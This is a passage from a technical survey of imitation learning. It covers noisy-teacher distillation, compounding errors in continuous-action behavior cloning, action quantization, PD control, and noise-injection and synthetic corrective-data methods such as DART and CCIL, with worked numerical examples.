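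The noise in this task is close to the worst case in the theory, because nobody can recover from an error. The teacher's labels also became random once the student had written a wrong digit. Standard on-policy distillation therefore failed, since a student that samples its tokens soon makes a mistake and gets useless labels for the rest of the text. In further runs with shorter sums and less noise, the NAIL variants remained reliable. Cloning got worse as the sums became longer and noisier, although a little noise sometimes helped, perhaps by exposing the student to unusual states.

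The second task was GSM-8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The teacher was a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. To make the teacher noisy, the experimenters raised its sampling *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, from 1 to 4. This reduced its accuracy from 60% to 0%. Before training, the student solved 9% of the problems.

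With the teacher at temperature 1, all the on-policy methods clearly beat cloning, and the forward versions of both standard on-policy distillation and the NAIL variant reached roughly 40%. With the teacher at temperature 4, cloning and standard on-policy distillation stayed at 0%, while the reverse version of the NAIL variant improved on the untrained student. Sriraman and colleagues report in their main text that the forward version of the NAIL variant failed at this temperature, but in their appendix that it also improved on the untrained student.

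The addition task supports the theory more directly than GSM-8K does. In GSM-8K, the student is much smaller than the teacher, so misspecification could explain why cloning lost even to methods using the less noisy teacher, and Sriraman and colleagues consider this likely. A teacher that fails 40% of the problems is also far from noise-free. Raising the temperature changes the probability of every token instead of mixing in a fixed share of noise, so it doesn't match the noise model the theorems assume. Anyone who controls the teacher can also lower its temperature to reduce the noise.

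Querying the teacher is not enough by itself. In both tasks, standard on-policy distillation failed along with cloning when the teacher was noisy. The student's own text also had to stay close to what the teacher could usefully comment on. The theorems apply more narrowly, since they treat slips as independent draws at each state and most assume the learner knows the noise exactly. Like DAgger, the methods also need a demonstrator on call, which is cheap if the demonstrator is a language model but expensive if it is a person.

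## Exponential error growth when actions are continuous

Foster and colleagues' guarantee for a deterministic demonstrator depends on how many rollouts contain no disagreement. A policy that chooses among a few buttons can match the demonstrator at every step of most episodes. But when the action is a real number, such as a steering angle, a learned angle of 4.9997 degrees counts as a disagreement with a demonstrated 5 degrees, just as 40 degrees would. The learned policy almost never reproduces a whole episode exactly, so the squared Hellinger distance D² takes its largest value, 2, and the bound R·D² allows the loss of all the reward.

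When actions are continuous, more data does not reduce the worst-case rate at which a learner disagrees with the demonstrator. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this for a simple case in which a learner sees n exact values of an unknown function on the interval from 0 to 1, whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n, but in the worst case its estimate at a new point is not exactly right with probability 1. After 1,000 samples, the typical error is about 0.001, but the disagreement rate is still 100%. The theorem of Foster and colleagues remains valid for a finite set of policies that includes the demonstrator's exact policy, but training a network on real-valued actions hardly ever finds that policy.

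The difficulty arises when the demonstrator's actions don't vary. Suppose that the demonstrator and the learner both add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and that their average actions differ by 0.01. For one step, D² is 0.0025 if σ = 0.1 but almost 2 if σ = 0.001. A guarantee for precise demonstrators therefore has to depend on the distance between the actions and on whether the physical system magnifies small differences.

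### A deviation that grows by 5% per step

Let x be a machine's distance from its target position, which changes at each step according to

x′ = 0.95x + u,

where u is the action. Control engineers call the system under control the *plant*. The demonstrator plays u = −0.5x, which gives x′ = 0.45x, so any deviation shrinks by more than half at each step. If every demonstration starts within 0.001 of the target, the recorded states lie almost entirely at x = 0.

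A learned policy that uses u = +0.1x pushes in the wrong direction, but its action errors are tiny near x = 0. In a demonstration that starts at 0.001, they add up to 0.0011 over 200 steps, or about 0.0000055 per step. In the policy's own rollout, however, x′ = 1.05x, so the state grows by 5% per step.

| Steps after a deviation of 0.001 | Learned policy (u = 0.1x) | Demonstrator (u = −0.5x) | No action (u = 0) |
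|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.011 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000077 |
| 100 | 0.13 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.0000059 |
| 200 | 17 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.000000035 |

If each step earns 1 point minus the deviation, or 0 points once the deviation exceeds 1, the learned policy loses about 78 of 200 points. Reducing the initial deviation helps little, since halving it delays the growth by 14 steps and dividing it by 1,000 delays it by 142.

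The demonstrator can easily correct mistakes in this task. After a deviation of size δ, the demonstrator's remaining deviations add up to only 1.8δ, so the recoverability μ is small. But here the learned policy makes the later decisions.

The example illustrates the mechanism but does not prove that learning is hard. Playing zero would be safe here, because the plant returns to its target by itself. It would even fit the demonstrations slightly better than u = 0.1x, so a learner that favors small actions would avoid the problem. Also, one exact pair of a nonzero x and its action determines a linear policy. A theorem about all learning methods needs a system in which playing zero contradicts the demonstrations and the demonstrations do not determine the right correction.

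### Open-loop and closed-loop stability

*Incremental stability* is the property that two trajectories stay close, or converge, if they start close together or receive slightly different inputs. Simchowitz and colleagues use a very strong version, in which the effect of any difference fades exponentially. For constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1, two trajectories with states x and x′ and inputs u and u′ must satisfy

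‖xₜ₊₁ − x′ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ Cρᵗ‖x₁ − x′₁‖ + Σₖ Cρᵗ⁻ᵏ‖uₖ − u′ₖ‖, with k running from 1 to t.

A plant is *open-loop stable* if this condition holds when the inputs are the actions themselves, applied regardless of the state. A plant and a policy are *closed-loop stable* together if it holds when the policy responds to each state and the inputs are perturbations added to its actions. The plant x′ = 0.95x + u is open-loop stable with C = 1 and ρ = 0.95, and it is closed-loop stable with the demonstrator, with ρ = 0.45. It is not closed-loop stable with the learned policy, because deviations grow by 5% per step.

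Open-loop stability is a realistic assumption for many robot arms, but not for robots that have to balance. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, point out that a policy often outputs a target position, and a fast low-level controller then drives the arm towards it. Two arms that start in slightly different poses and receive the same targets end up in the same place.

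If the *learned* policy makes the closed loop stable, errors cannot compound much. Let L be the most that this policy's action changes per unit of change in the state. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the rollout gap is then at most (2 + L)·C/(1 − ρ) times the total action error on the demonstrator's states over the episode. They assume a reward between 0 and 1 per step that changes no faster than the state and the action do. In the example, a learned policy u = −0.4x has L = 0.4 and ρ = 0.55, so the factor is 5.3 at any horizon.

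Earlier guarantees for continuous control also relied on stability. Zhang and colleagues credit Tu and colleagues (2022) and Pfrommer and colleagues (2022) with proposing to analyze compounding errors through stability. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, these earlier methods needed more than plain cloning. Block and colleagues (2024), for example, combined a hierarchy that stabilizes the trajectories with targeted additions to the data. These results left open whether cloning from recordings alone is enough when the plant and the demonstrator are both well behaved.

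### Two plants that need opposite corrections

Simchowitz and colleagues answer that question with two plants that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. The numbers below are for one setting of the construction's adjustable parameter. The state has coordinates x and y, and the action has components u and v.

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.2x + 0.3y + u | −0.95x + 0.3y + u |
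| Next y | −0.3x + 0.6y + v | 0.6y + v |
| Demonstrator's u | −1.2x − 0.3y | 0.95x − 0.3y |
| Demonstrator's v | 0.3x | 0 |

Both plants are open-loop stable, and each is closed-loop stable with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator brings x to exactly 0 in one step, while y shrinks by 40% per step. If every demonstration starts with x = 0, the two demonstrators take the same actions, u = −0.3y and v = 0, and visit the same states. The learner therefore cannot tell which plant it faces from any amount of such data.

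A learner that copies these actions still has to choose a response to x, say u = ax − 0.3y. The next x is then (1.2 + a)x on plant A and (a − 0.95)x on plant B. Deviations shrink on plant A only if a lies between −2.2 and −0.2, and on plant B only if it lies between −0.05 and 1.95. These ranges do not overlap. The best compromise, a = −0.125, makes deviations grow by 7.5% per step on both plants, so a deviation of 0.001 reaches 1.4 after 100 steps.

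A policy that outputs zero would be safe on both plants, but it does not match the demonstrated actions. If y is initially uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the policy's average error at the first step is 0.15, and more demonstrations do not reduce it.

An accurate copy can be more dangerous than doing nothing. On plant A, x would grow by 20% per step on its own, but a positive x pushes y down, and a negative y pulls x back. The demonstrator's −0.3y cancels this pull, which is harmless because the demonstrator also corrects x directly. The learner copies the cancellation from the recordings without learning the correction that has to accompany it.

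The full construction also needs a way for the learner to reach a nonzero x, so half of the episodes start in a separate region where the demonstrator's action is an unknown curved function of the state. The exact action there leads to the origin, but an error puts the learner at a small nonzero x. The demonstrator always lands on the origin and stays there, so the recordings never show how to return to it. A smooth policy is almost linear near any point, so the linear calculation also describes how small deviations grow under a smooth neural network.

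### What the lower bounds cover

The resulting theorem applies to policies that Simchowitz and colleagues call *simple*. Such a policy is Markovian, and its average action is a smooth function of the state. It may add noise, but the noise must have the same distribution in every state. Deterministic networks and networks with Gaussian noise of fixed width both qualify. With n demonstrations, some learning method has an action error of at most order n^(−s/k) on the demonstrator's states, summed over the episode. Here k is the number of inputs of the unknown function and s describes how smooth it is. But for every method that returns simple policies, there is a problem in the family where

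J(π*) − J(π̂) ≥ c · min{ 1.05ᴴ · n^(−s/k), 1/(ML²) }.

The constant c depends only on s and k, L again limits the slope of the learned policy, and M limits how quickly the slope changes. Every plant in the family is stable both in open loop and in closed loop with its demonstrator.

For s = k = 2, the training error is of order 1/n. Ignoring constants, the gap with 10,000 demonstrations is at least 0.013 at a horizon of 100, and the exponential term reaches 1 at a horizon of 189. With a hundred times as many demonstrations, it reaches 1 only 94 steps later.

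The quadratic bound εH² is consistent with an exponential lower bound because its ε is the rate at which the learner's actions differ from the expert's, which is 1 here. The exponential lower bound compares the performance gap with the size of those differences, which can be tiny.

The growth also stops at 1/(ML²), which does not increase with the horizon, so the theorem proves a substantial loss but does not prove that a long episode loses most of its reward. A separate result shows that the loss does not come only from rare disasters, since the cost reaches this size, up to constants, with a probability that depends on neither n nor H.

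The theorem applies no matter how the learner uses the data. It covers cloning, methods that infer a reward from the recordings, and offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the reward function.

Policies outside the simple class can do better. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate this with a plant x′ = ±ρx + u, where ρ is above 1 and the learner does not know the sign. Take ρ = 1.05. Any smooth deterministic policy lets deviations grow by at least 5% per step for one of the two signs, but three other kinds of policy avoid the worst:

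- A policy with memory can work out the sign from how the state changed in the first step, and then cancel the deviation exactly.
- A policy whose randomness depends on the state can toss a coin between u = 1.05x and u = −1.05x. Half the time it lands on zero and stays there, and otherwise the deviation grows by a factor of 2.1. After 10 steps, only one rollout in 1,024 still has a deviation, though it has grown about 1,700-fold.
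- A policy with abrupt jumps can switch between the two actions in ever narrower bands around zero. A deviation then never grows by more than a factor of 4.4.

For policies whose randomness depends on the state but whose average action is smooth, a weaker lower bound holds. The error still shrinks more slowly than the training error as data accumulate, but it need not grow exponentially to a fixed size. The error measure used for this result gives extra weight to rare, large costs.

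They also trained networks on the construction behind the theorem. When a deterministic network was cloned with squared loss, its errors grew quickly along the rollout, and its rollout cost rose during training while its validation loss fell. A diffusion policy, which samples its actions and can represent several distinct options, did better, and executing several predicted actions open loop helped further. In long rollouts, random actions beat the learned policies because the plant settles on its own. The plant was built to be difficult, so these experiments confirm the mechanism but do not indicate how common it is.

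#### Plants that are unstable without control

The situation is worse if only the demonstrator keeps the plant stable. For this case, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a gap of order min{2ᴴ·n^(−s/k), 1} for every method that learns from the recordings alone, including methods whose policies have memory, randomness or jumps. At this rate, an error of 0.0001 can grow to order 1 within 14 steps. The proof requires H ≤ ½e^(d/8), where d is the dimension of the state, so a horizon of 100 needs at least 43 dimensions. With few dimensions, a policy can quickly try out the possible corrections, as the three policies above do.

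These limits apply to recordings that closely follow the demonstrator's path. If the recorded states are spread out enough around that path, even plain cloning with a simple policy avoids the exponential growth.

#### The learner doesn't know the plant

All these lower bounds assume the learner does not know how the plant responds to actions. A learner who knew it faced plant A could choose a = −1.2 and avoid the exponential error growth. More generally, if the demonstrator's closed loop is stable, a learner who knows the plant can restrict its search to policies that also stabilize it, although this search may take a lot of computation. Knowing the transitions helped in the same way in Rajaraman's dead-end environments.

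A few steps of practice would also distinguish plant A from plant B, because after a small push in x, x is positive on one and negative on the other. The theorems therefore don't apply to a robotics team that tests its policy, sees it drift, and changes something.

### The flat result on the walking task

These lower bounds seem to conflict with the Walker2d experiment, where the actions were continuous and cloning lost no more reward in longer episodes. The demonstrations were deterministic, so variation in the demonstrator's actions did not make the distributions easier to match. Foster and colleagues trained the demonstrator with Gaussian action noise but always recorded its average action, and used a Gaussian policy only for the learner.

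Their own theorem does not explain the result either, because the learner's action differs from the expert's at almost every step. The log loss was apparently not essential, since a learner trained with squared error did about as well.

The Walker2d experiment is consistent with the lower bounds, which only establish that some problems in a broad family are hard. The theorem for unstable plants is the relevant one because the walking figure would fall without control. For the figure's 17-dimensional state, however, the proof covers horizons of only about 4 steps, and the experiment used 50 to 500. The learned policy probably kept the gait stable, since a deviation that grew by 5% per step would have grown by a factor of more than 10¹⁰ over 500 steps. Cloning worked on this continuous control task, but the experiment does not show which feature of the task was responsible.

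### Rounding actions to a finite set

Many robot policies now use the architecture of language models, which predict one symbol from a finite list. Engineers therefore *quantize* the actions, replacing each one with the nearest entry on a list. With 1,000 equal bins between −1 and 1, the rounding error is at most 0.001. Rounding makes it possible again for the policy to match the demonstrator exactly, so the log-loss guarantee applies to the choice of symbol. But the robot executes rounded actions, while the recorded states came from the demonstrator's exact ones. Simchowitz and colleagues warn that this small mismatch can grow exponentially.

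Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, give conditions under which it does not. They require that differences in the executed actions have a fading effect on the demonstrator's trajectories, which is a form of open-loop stability. The policies must also be smooth in a special sense. The probability that a policy acts differently in two nearby states must be at most proportional to the distance between them. If the set of policies contains the demonstrator's rounded policy, and that policy is random, the gap is with high probability at most of order

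H·√(log|Π|/n) + H²·ε_q,

where ε_q is the average rounding error per step. The term with n has the same form as in the theorem for varying demonstrators without rounding. For H = 100 and ε_q = 0.001, the rounding term is 10 points, before constant factors.

The H² comes from the same kind of counting as in εH². As long as the learner has chosen the same symbols as the demonstrator would have, stability keeps its state within a distance of order ε_q of the demonstrator's. Smoothness then limits the probability of a different symbol at the next step to order ε_q, so the probability over the whole episode is at most of order H·ε_q. The learner loses at most H points by choosing a different symbol, which gives an expected loss of order H²·ε_q. Deviations don't multiply from step to step, so the error doesn't grow exponentially.

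This smoothness condition is much stronger than a limit on the policy's slope. A deterministic policy fails it unless its action is the same in every state, because any two different actions count as completely different, however close they are. For such policies, Cao and Xie ignore action differences below a small threshold. The quadratic term then disappears if the demonstrator's action changes slowly enough with the state. If a steady action error of size r moves the state by at most g·r, this requires roughly g·L < 1, where L is the slope of the demonstrator's policy.

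The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. It fails in the plant x′ = 0.95x + u, where g is 20 and L is 0.5. Yet if a policy copied the demonstrator with rounded actions, its distance from the target would never exceed about 1.8 times the largest rounding error, plus the fading effect of its starting position.

Cao and Xie also apply their argument to the setting of Simchowitz and colleagues, without rounding. If the plant is stable and the learned policy is smooth in their sense, the gap is at most of order H times the summed action error on the demonstrator's states. However, a policy that is smooth in this sense must be random. If the demonstrator is deterministic, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds about 0.8σ to the action error at every step, and shrinking σ makes the policy less smooth. The result avoids exponential growth by ruling out the very small training errors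 in the lower bound.

#### Choosing the list of actions

Equal bins keep every rounding error small. A *learned* quantizer chooses its allowed actions to fit the demonstrations, which can make the average rounding error small while leaving large errors in rarely visited states. Cao and Xie construct a stable plant and a deterministic demonstrator whose action changes gradually, for which the average rounding error is of order ε_q but the gap is a fixed fraction of H, even with unlimited data. They therefore recommend equal bins for deterministic demonstrators. Their example doesn't imply that every learned quantizer behaves this badly, and practitioners can check for large rounding errors near the recorded states.

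When the policy isn't smooth, Cao and Xie propose learning a model of how the state responds to the rounded actions. The policy runs in this model from the real starting state, and the robot executes the resulting actions without observing its real state. This reduces the rounding term from H²·ε_q to H·ε_q, or from 10 points to 0.1 in the example above. The method needs a stable plant and a model that stays accurate for the whole episode. Such a model may be hard to learn, and Cao and Xie suggest using the method over short stretches.

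They also prove that, in the worst case, a loss of order H·(1/n + ε_q) is unavoidable for deterministic demonstrators, and a loss of order H·(1/√n + ε_q) for random ones. This result covers methods that build each step's policy without data from later steps. More demonstrations can therefore shrink the part of the loss that depends on n toward zero, but only a finer grid can reduce the H·ε_q part.

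### The controller between the policy and the robot

The low-level controller that makes many robot arms stable also determines how much each action error moves the arm. A common type, the *PD controller*, works like a spring and a damper. It pulls each joint towards the target position with a strength K_p, the *stiffness*, and resists motion with a strength K_d, the *damping*. If the policy's target is off by ξ, the joint's position error e obeys

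m·ë = −K_p·e − K_d·ė + K_p·ξ,

where m is the inertia and the dots mark rates of change. Stiffness appears twice, because a stiff controller corrects position errors strongly but also follows a wrong target more faithfully.

In Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, the action errors are independent from step to step and average to zero. For a single joint in continuous time, where ξ is white noise of intensity σ², the position error then settles at a variance of

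σ²·K_p / (2K_d).

Quadrupling the stiffness doubles the typical position error, and quadrupling the damping halves it. If the controller updates often enough, the same pattern holds for a policy that sends targets at fixed intervals.

This affects how to read held-out error. Seo bounds the probability that the arm ever leaves a tolerance of r around the demonstrated path. For one joint, the bound is

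2(H + 1) · exp( −r² / (2Γ·ℓ) ),

where ℓ is the mean squared action error, estimated from the validation loss plus an allowance for generalization, and Γ measures how much the controller amplifies action errors. Suppose that a stiff controller has Γ = 4 and ℓ = 1, and a compliant one has Γ = 1 and ℓ = 2, in units where r² = 80. For 100 steps, the bound is about 0.9% with the stiff controller and 0.00004% with the compliant one, although the compliant one has twice the validation loss.

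Seo's analysis builds on experiments by Bronars and colleagues, who found that compliant, heavily damped controllers gave more successful rollouts despite higher validation loss. Under Seo's assumptions, these controllers have the best bound, and stiff, lightly damped controllers have the worst. Whether compliant, lightly damped controllers are better than stiff, heavily damped ones depends on the robot.

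Assuming that errors are independent rules out the exponential growth described above. In the example with u = 0.1x, the error at each step was proportional to the current deviation and always pushed in the harmful direction. Independent errors partly cancel, and a stable controller damps the effect of old ones, so the position error levels off. Seo considers the assumption most suitable for fast control with errors from sources such as sensor noise and rounding. For errors that persist, he suggests inflating the error term in the bound, but this still does not model a policy whose errors grow because of its own deviations. A well-chosen controller can reduce the deviations that a policy has to handle, but it cannot guarantee that the policy responds to them in the right direction.

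## Noise injection and synthetic corrective data

A cloned policy can learn to return to the demonstrated path if its data contain examples of returning. DAgger obtains these examples by running a partly trained policy and having the demonstrator label the states it reaches with the correct actions. Engineers can also obtain them without running the policy, either by disturbing the demonstrator's actions during recording or by calculating corrections from the recordings afterwards. Pomerleau's shifted and rotated camera images were an early example of the second approach.

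### Disturbing the demonstrator

Suppose a program adds a small random angle to each of a driver's steering commands before it reaches the wheels. When the car drifts left, the driver steers right, and the recording pairs a state half a meter from the lane's center with a suitable action. The program must record the angle the driver commanded, because a policy trained on the angle that reached the wheels would learn to copy the disturbances, like the slips that Sriraman and colleagues studied.

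Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, developed an algorithm of this kind that also decides how much noise to add. They want the noise to resemble the finished policy's errors, so that the demonstrator visits roughly the states that the policy will visit. The algorithm works as follows:

1. The demonstrator records some episodes with an initial noise level, which may be zero.
2. The algorithm trains a policy on these episodes by ordinary cloning.
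3. It compares the policy's actions with the demonstrator's at the recorded states and calculates the covariance matrix of the differences, Σ̂ = (1/H) · E[ Σₜ (π̂(sₜ) − π*(sₜ))(π̂(sₜ) − π*(sₜ))ᵀ ].
4. It scales this matrix to match a guess, α, of the finished policy's total error per episode.
5. The demonstrator records more episodes with Gaussian noise of this covariance, and the algorithm retrains the policy on all the data. Steps 3 to 5 can be repeated.

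The covariance matrix describes the size and direction of the errors. If the policy makes larger errors in steering than in speed, the noise mostly disturbs the steering. When the demonstrator chooses among buttons, the program presses a wrong button with a probability equal to the policy's disagreement rate. The algorithm needs the guess α because it sets the noise before the finished policy exists.

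Laskey and colleagues derive this rule from a bound on covariate shift. If the error at each step lies between 0 and 1, the policy's total error in its own rollouts differs from its total error on the noisy demonstrations by at most H·√(KL/2). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions of episodes differ. Without noise, the divergence is infinite if the policy makes any error, because a deterministic demonstrator never produces an episode with that error.

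The bound is too loose to predict performance. For a policy that chooses between two buttons and disagrees with the demonstrator in 0.1% of the states it visits, the bound still allows a difference of 63 errors per episode with matched noise and H = 100. For continuous actions, the divergence remains infinite even with noise unless the learned policy is itself random. Support for DART therefore comes mainly from its experiments.

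In simulation, the demonstrator was a trained network controlling one of four walking or running figures. DART matched DAgger on all four, while plain cloning did worse on the two-legged walker and the humanoid. On the humanoid, the noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5% during recording, while DAgger's unfinished policies received over 80% less reward than the demonstrator, which on a physical robot could mean many falls. DART also took about a third of DAgger's computing time on the humanoid because it retrained the policy less often.

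The size of the noise mattered. Noise with a variance of 1 in every action dimension worked badly and produced unsafe policies. Laskey and colleagues also tried noise with randomly chosen directions, which did about as well as DART when its total size was right, but greatly increased the policy's errors when it was much larger or smaller.

In the physical test, a Toyota robot had to push objects aside in a cupboard to clear a path to a mustard bottle. Four people with robotics experience each recorded 10 episodes without noise, then 30 more with each method. The policies controlled the robot from camera images, and the table shows how often they cleared a path.

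| Recording method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 49% |
| DART, noise variance 3 times the measured error | 79% |
| DART, noise variance 6 times the measured error | 72% |

The operators gave about the same number of demonstrations for each method, so noise produced a large gain with little extra recording time. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the higher noise level may have been too much for the operators. With only four operators, however, the difference between 79% and 72% could also be due to chance.

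### A guarantee for a single round of noise

DART trains a policy between rounds of recording and uses it to set the noise. Zhang and colleagues prove that one round with a fixed noise level is enough to avoid exponential error growth, even if the system is unstable without control.

Plants A and B show why noise helps. Their demonstrators keep x at 0, so the clean recordings are identical even though the two plants need opposite corrections. Noise in the action u pushes x away from 0. If x reaches 0.05 while y is 0, the demonstrator chooses u = −0.06 on plant A and u = +0.0475 on plant B. The learner can determine which correction to copy from a single recording of this kind.

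Noise also raises the training error of harmful policies. On the plant x′ = 0.95x + u, where the demonstrator used u = −0.5x, the harmful policy u = 0.1x had an average error of 0.0000055 per step. If each executed action includes random noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the typical recorded state is about 0.065 from the target. The harmful policy's typical error is then about 0.04 per step, which ordinary training would correct.

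For the theorem, half of the episodes are clean. In the other half, the program adds a random vector of length at most σ to each action but records the intended action. The theorem bounds the *trajectory error*, which compares the learned policy and the demonstrator from the same starting state. It adds up the squared differences between their states and actions, counting each step as at most 1. The result is

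trajectory error ≤ C · (H/σ²) · (squared action error on the mixed data, summed over the episode).

C depends on how stable and smooth the system is, but not on the horizon H. With σ = 0.5, H/σ² is 400 for 100 steps and 4,000 for 1,000 steps. By contrast, a deviation that grows by 5% per step grows about 10²¹-fold over 1,000 steps.

The theorem requires the demonstrator to keep the system incrementally stable, so that it recovers from small disturbances. The demonstrator, the learned policy and the plant must also be smooth, meaning their slopes change at a limited rate. The noise must stay below a limit that depends on this smoothness.

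#### Why random noise covers the right states

Random noise can work even though no one knows the learned policy's errors in advance. The noise and the errors both affect the state only through actions, so the noise pushes the state furthest in the directions where the errors would also grow most. It barely reaches some other directions, but errors there grow slowly too, so the noise doesn't have to reach every possible state.

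The clean half of the data is needed because, in a curved system, disturbances to the left and right do not cancel exactly, so noisy episodes follow a slightly different path on average. Zhang and colleagues construct two demonstrators that a learner could distinguish with one clean episode. When the system has many action dimensions, noisy episodes alone almost never reveal the difference, and any learner trained only on them has a trajectory error of at least order σ⁴. Adding clean episodes removes this error, so the noise can be much larger than the learner's own errors.

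#### Whether queries are unnecessary

Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-optimal imitation does not require repeated, adaptive queries to the demonstrator. This holds under the theorem's assumptions, but the demonstrator must still be available for one round of recording with disturbances. The theorem also assumes that the demonstrator's actions are a fixed function of the state, which is not true of people, and contact between objects often violates its smoothness condition. Zhang and colleagues leave open how much additional rounds of interaction would help in practice.

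In their simulations, with trained networks as demonstrators, one round of noise did about as well as DAgger and DART on HalfCheetah, a running figure. Plain noise was more reliable on a humanoid, where poor rollouts by early policies could hurt DAgger and overly aggressive noise could hurt DART.

Tests on the running figure also confirmed two details of the method. Noise with σ = 1 changed each of the six action values by about 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. At that noise level, training on the noisy actions gave very poor results, while training on the intended actions improved performance. The share of clean episodes made little difference once there were enough noisy ones.

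Such simple noise succeeded here, while equal noise in every dimension gave bad results in DART, but the two experiments did not test the same recipe. The equal noise in DART had a standard deviation of 1 in each action value, more than twice as large as the noise in this experiment, and Laskey and colleagues did not deliberately mix clean and noisy episodes.

#### Demonstrations that are already spread out

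Demonstrations can also cover the area around the path without injected noise. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning has limited compounding error if the demonstrations are sufficiently *spread*, meaning that their probability density is not concentrated in a thin region. The proof assumes that the demonstrator is smooth and stabilizes the plant, which may be unstable on its own.

On the plant x′ = 0.95x + u, demonstrations that start anywhere between −1 and 1 would provide variety at the beginning of the episode. The harmful policy u = 0.1x then has an average error of 0.3 at the first step. Varied starting positions therefore help even without any disturbance, but a good demonstrator quickly removes the variety, shrinking a deviation of 1 to about 0.0003 after ten steps. Noise at every step produces new deviations throughout the episode.

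### The cost to people and robots

Disturbing a robot near a person, a cliff or a fragile object can cause the kind of accident the data is meant to help prevent. Laskey and colleagues keep the demonstrator in control throughout, so the robot visits fewer bad states than in DAgger, but the noise can still push it into a bad state. Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in all directions may be unsuitable for highly dexterous robots. A disturbance of a few millimeters hardly affects an arm reaching across a table, but it can make a robot hand drop a coin.

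Noise can also make the labels worse. A driver needs perhaps a fifth of a second to react, so at ten decisions per second the first two actions recorded after a disturbance contain no correction. If the disturbances continue, the driver may overcorrect or grip the wheel more tightly. DART's theory assumes that the noise does not affect the demonstrator, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may be false for people.

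A program that acts as the demonstrator does not get tired or startled. *PredActor* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used such a program to train a controller for the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The program followed reference motions while the system added noise to its actions and sensor readings and pushed the robot. These episodes formed the first dataset, and later rounds resembled DAgger, with the program demonstrating from states the learned policy had reached. The final policy ran on the physical robot and responded to disturbances. Because it learned from both noisy demonstrations and interaction, its success does not show how much the noise contributed.

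### Adding noise to recorded states

The easiest way to make synthetic data is to move a recorded state slightly and keep its action. A pair (s, a) becomes (s + δ, a), where δ is a small random vector. This requires no new demonstrations, but the copied action may be wrong for the new state.

Whether a recorded action corrects a deviation depends on whether it specifies a target position or a movement. Suppose a robot hand should be at 5 cm and next at 6 cm, but it is at 4.8 cm. If the recorded action is the target position "6 cm", it brings the hand back to the path. If the recorded action is the movement "1 cm forward", the hand arrives at 5.8 cm and keeps its 0.2 cm error.

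Too much state noise also weakens the corrections the demonstrator showed. Suppose a demonstrator controls the unstable plant x′ = 1.05x + u with u = −0.6x, and the recorded states are typically 0.001 from the target. If the noise is typically 0.0005, a linear policy fitted with squared loss is u = −0.48x, and deviations shrink by 43% per step. If the noise is typically 0.01, the fitted policy is u = −0.006x, and deviations grow by 4.4% per step.

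In *Grasping with Chopsticks* (2020), Ke, Wang and colleagues used bounded noise to create corrective labels for a robot that picks up small objects with chopsticks. They also used a known invariance of the task to provide more data for the critical steps of a grasp. Together, the two techniques raised the success rate from 37.3% to 80%, close to the human demonstrator's 82.6%. This result does not show how much of the improvement came from each technique.

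### Calculating corrections with a learned model

A dynamics model, which predicts how the state changes, can provide a better action for a displaced state than a copy of the recorded one. *CCIL* (continuity-based corrective labels for imitation learning; Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains such a model on the demonstrations alone. The model f̂ predicts the change from one state to the next, so the predicted next state is s + f̂(s, a). Training penalizes predictions that change too steeply near the recorded states, on the assumption that small changes in most physical systems have small effects.

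CCIL then creates new pairs in one of two ways. In the *BackTrack* method, it looks for a state s̃ from which the demonstrator's action a*ₜ leads to the state s*ₜ where the demonstrator took it:

s̃ + f̂(s̃, a*ₜ) = s*ₜ.

In the *DisturbedAction* method, it changes the recorded action by a small random amount Δ and looks for a state from which the new action leads to the demonstrator's next state:

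s̃ + f̂(s̃, a*ₜ + Δ) = s*ₜ₊₁.

CCIL discards a generated state-action pair if its state s̃ is too far from the recorded state. It adds the remaining pairs to the demonstrations and trains the policy by ordinary cloning.

For example, on the plant x′ = 0.95x + u, the demonstrator at x = 0.1 takes the action −0.05 and reaches 0.045. With Δ = −0.01, the new action is −0.06, and an accurate model gives s̃ ≈ 0.1105 as the state from which this action also leads to 0.045. Training on the pair (s̃, −0.06) therefore teaches the policy to remove a deviation in one step.

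#### A wrong model gives a wrong correction

The demonstrations may not contain enough information to learn an accurate model. In this example, the demonstrator's action u is always −0.5x, so a learner cannot separate the effect of the action from the effect of the state. The false model x′ = 0.2x − 0.5u fits every recorded transition exactly. For the action −0.06, it gives s̃ = 0.075 and predicts a next state of 0.045. On the real plant, the next state is 0.011, so the distance from the demonstrated path grows from 0.025 to 0.034.

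A policy that fits both this pair and the recorded one would increase its action by 0.4 for each unit of x, and deviations would grow by 35% per step. A smaller Δ gives a closer state but the same wrong response, so discarding distant states doesn't solve the problem. The false model is also smooth, so a penalty on steep changes may not exclude it. The lower bounds of Simchowitz and colleagues apply to CCIL because it has only the recordings and trains a smooth policy. Real recordings usually vary more than the ones in this example. If a program has disturbed the actions and logged what the robot executed, the model can learn the effect of an action separately from the effect of the state.

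Ke and colleagues prove an upper bound on the model's error. For BackTrack, the bound is ε + (K₁ + K₂)·d, where ε is the model's error at the recorded state and d is the distance between the new state and the recorded one. K₁ and K₂ limit how quickly the model's predictions and the real changes vary with the state. If K₁ + K₂ is above 1, the bound exceeds d, the deviation that the label should correct. On a simulated pendulum, they calculated a bound of 0.065 for DisturbedAction labels with a displacement of 0.005. The measured error averaged 0.024, below the bound but still larger than the displacement.

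#### Contacts

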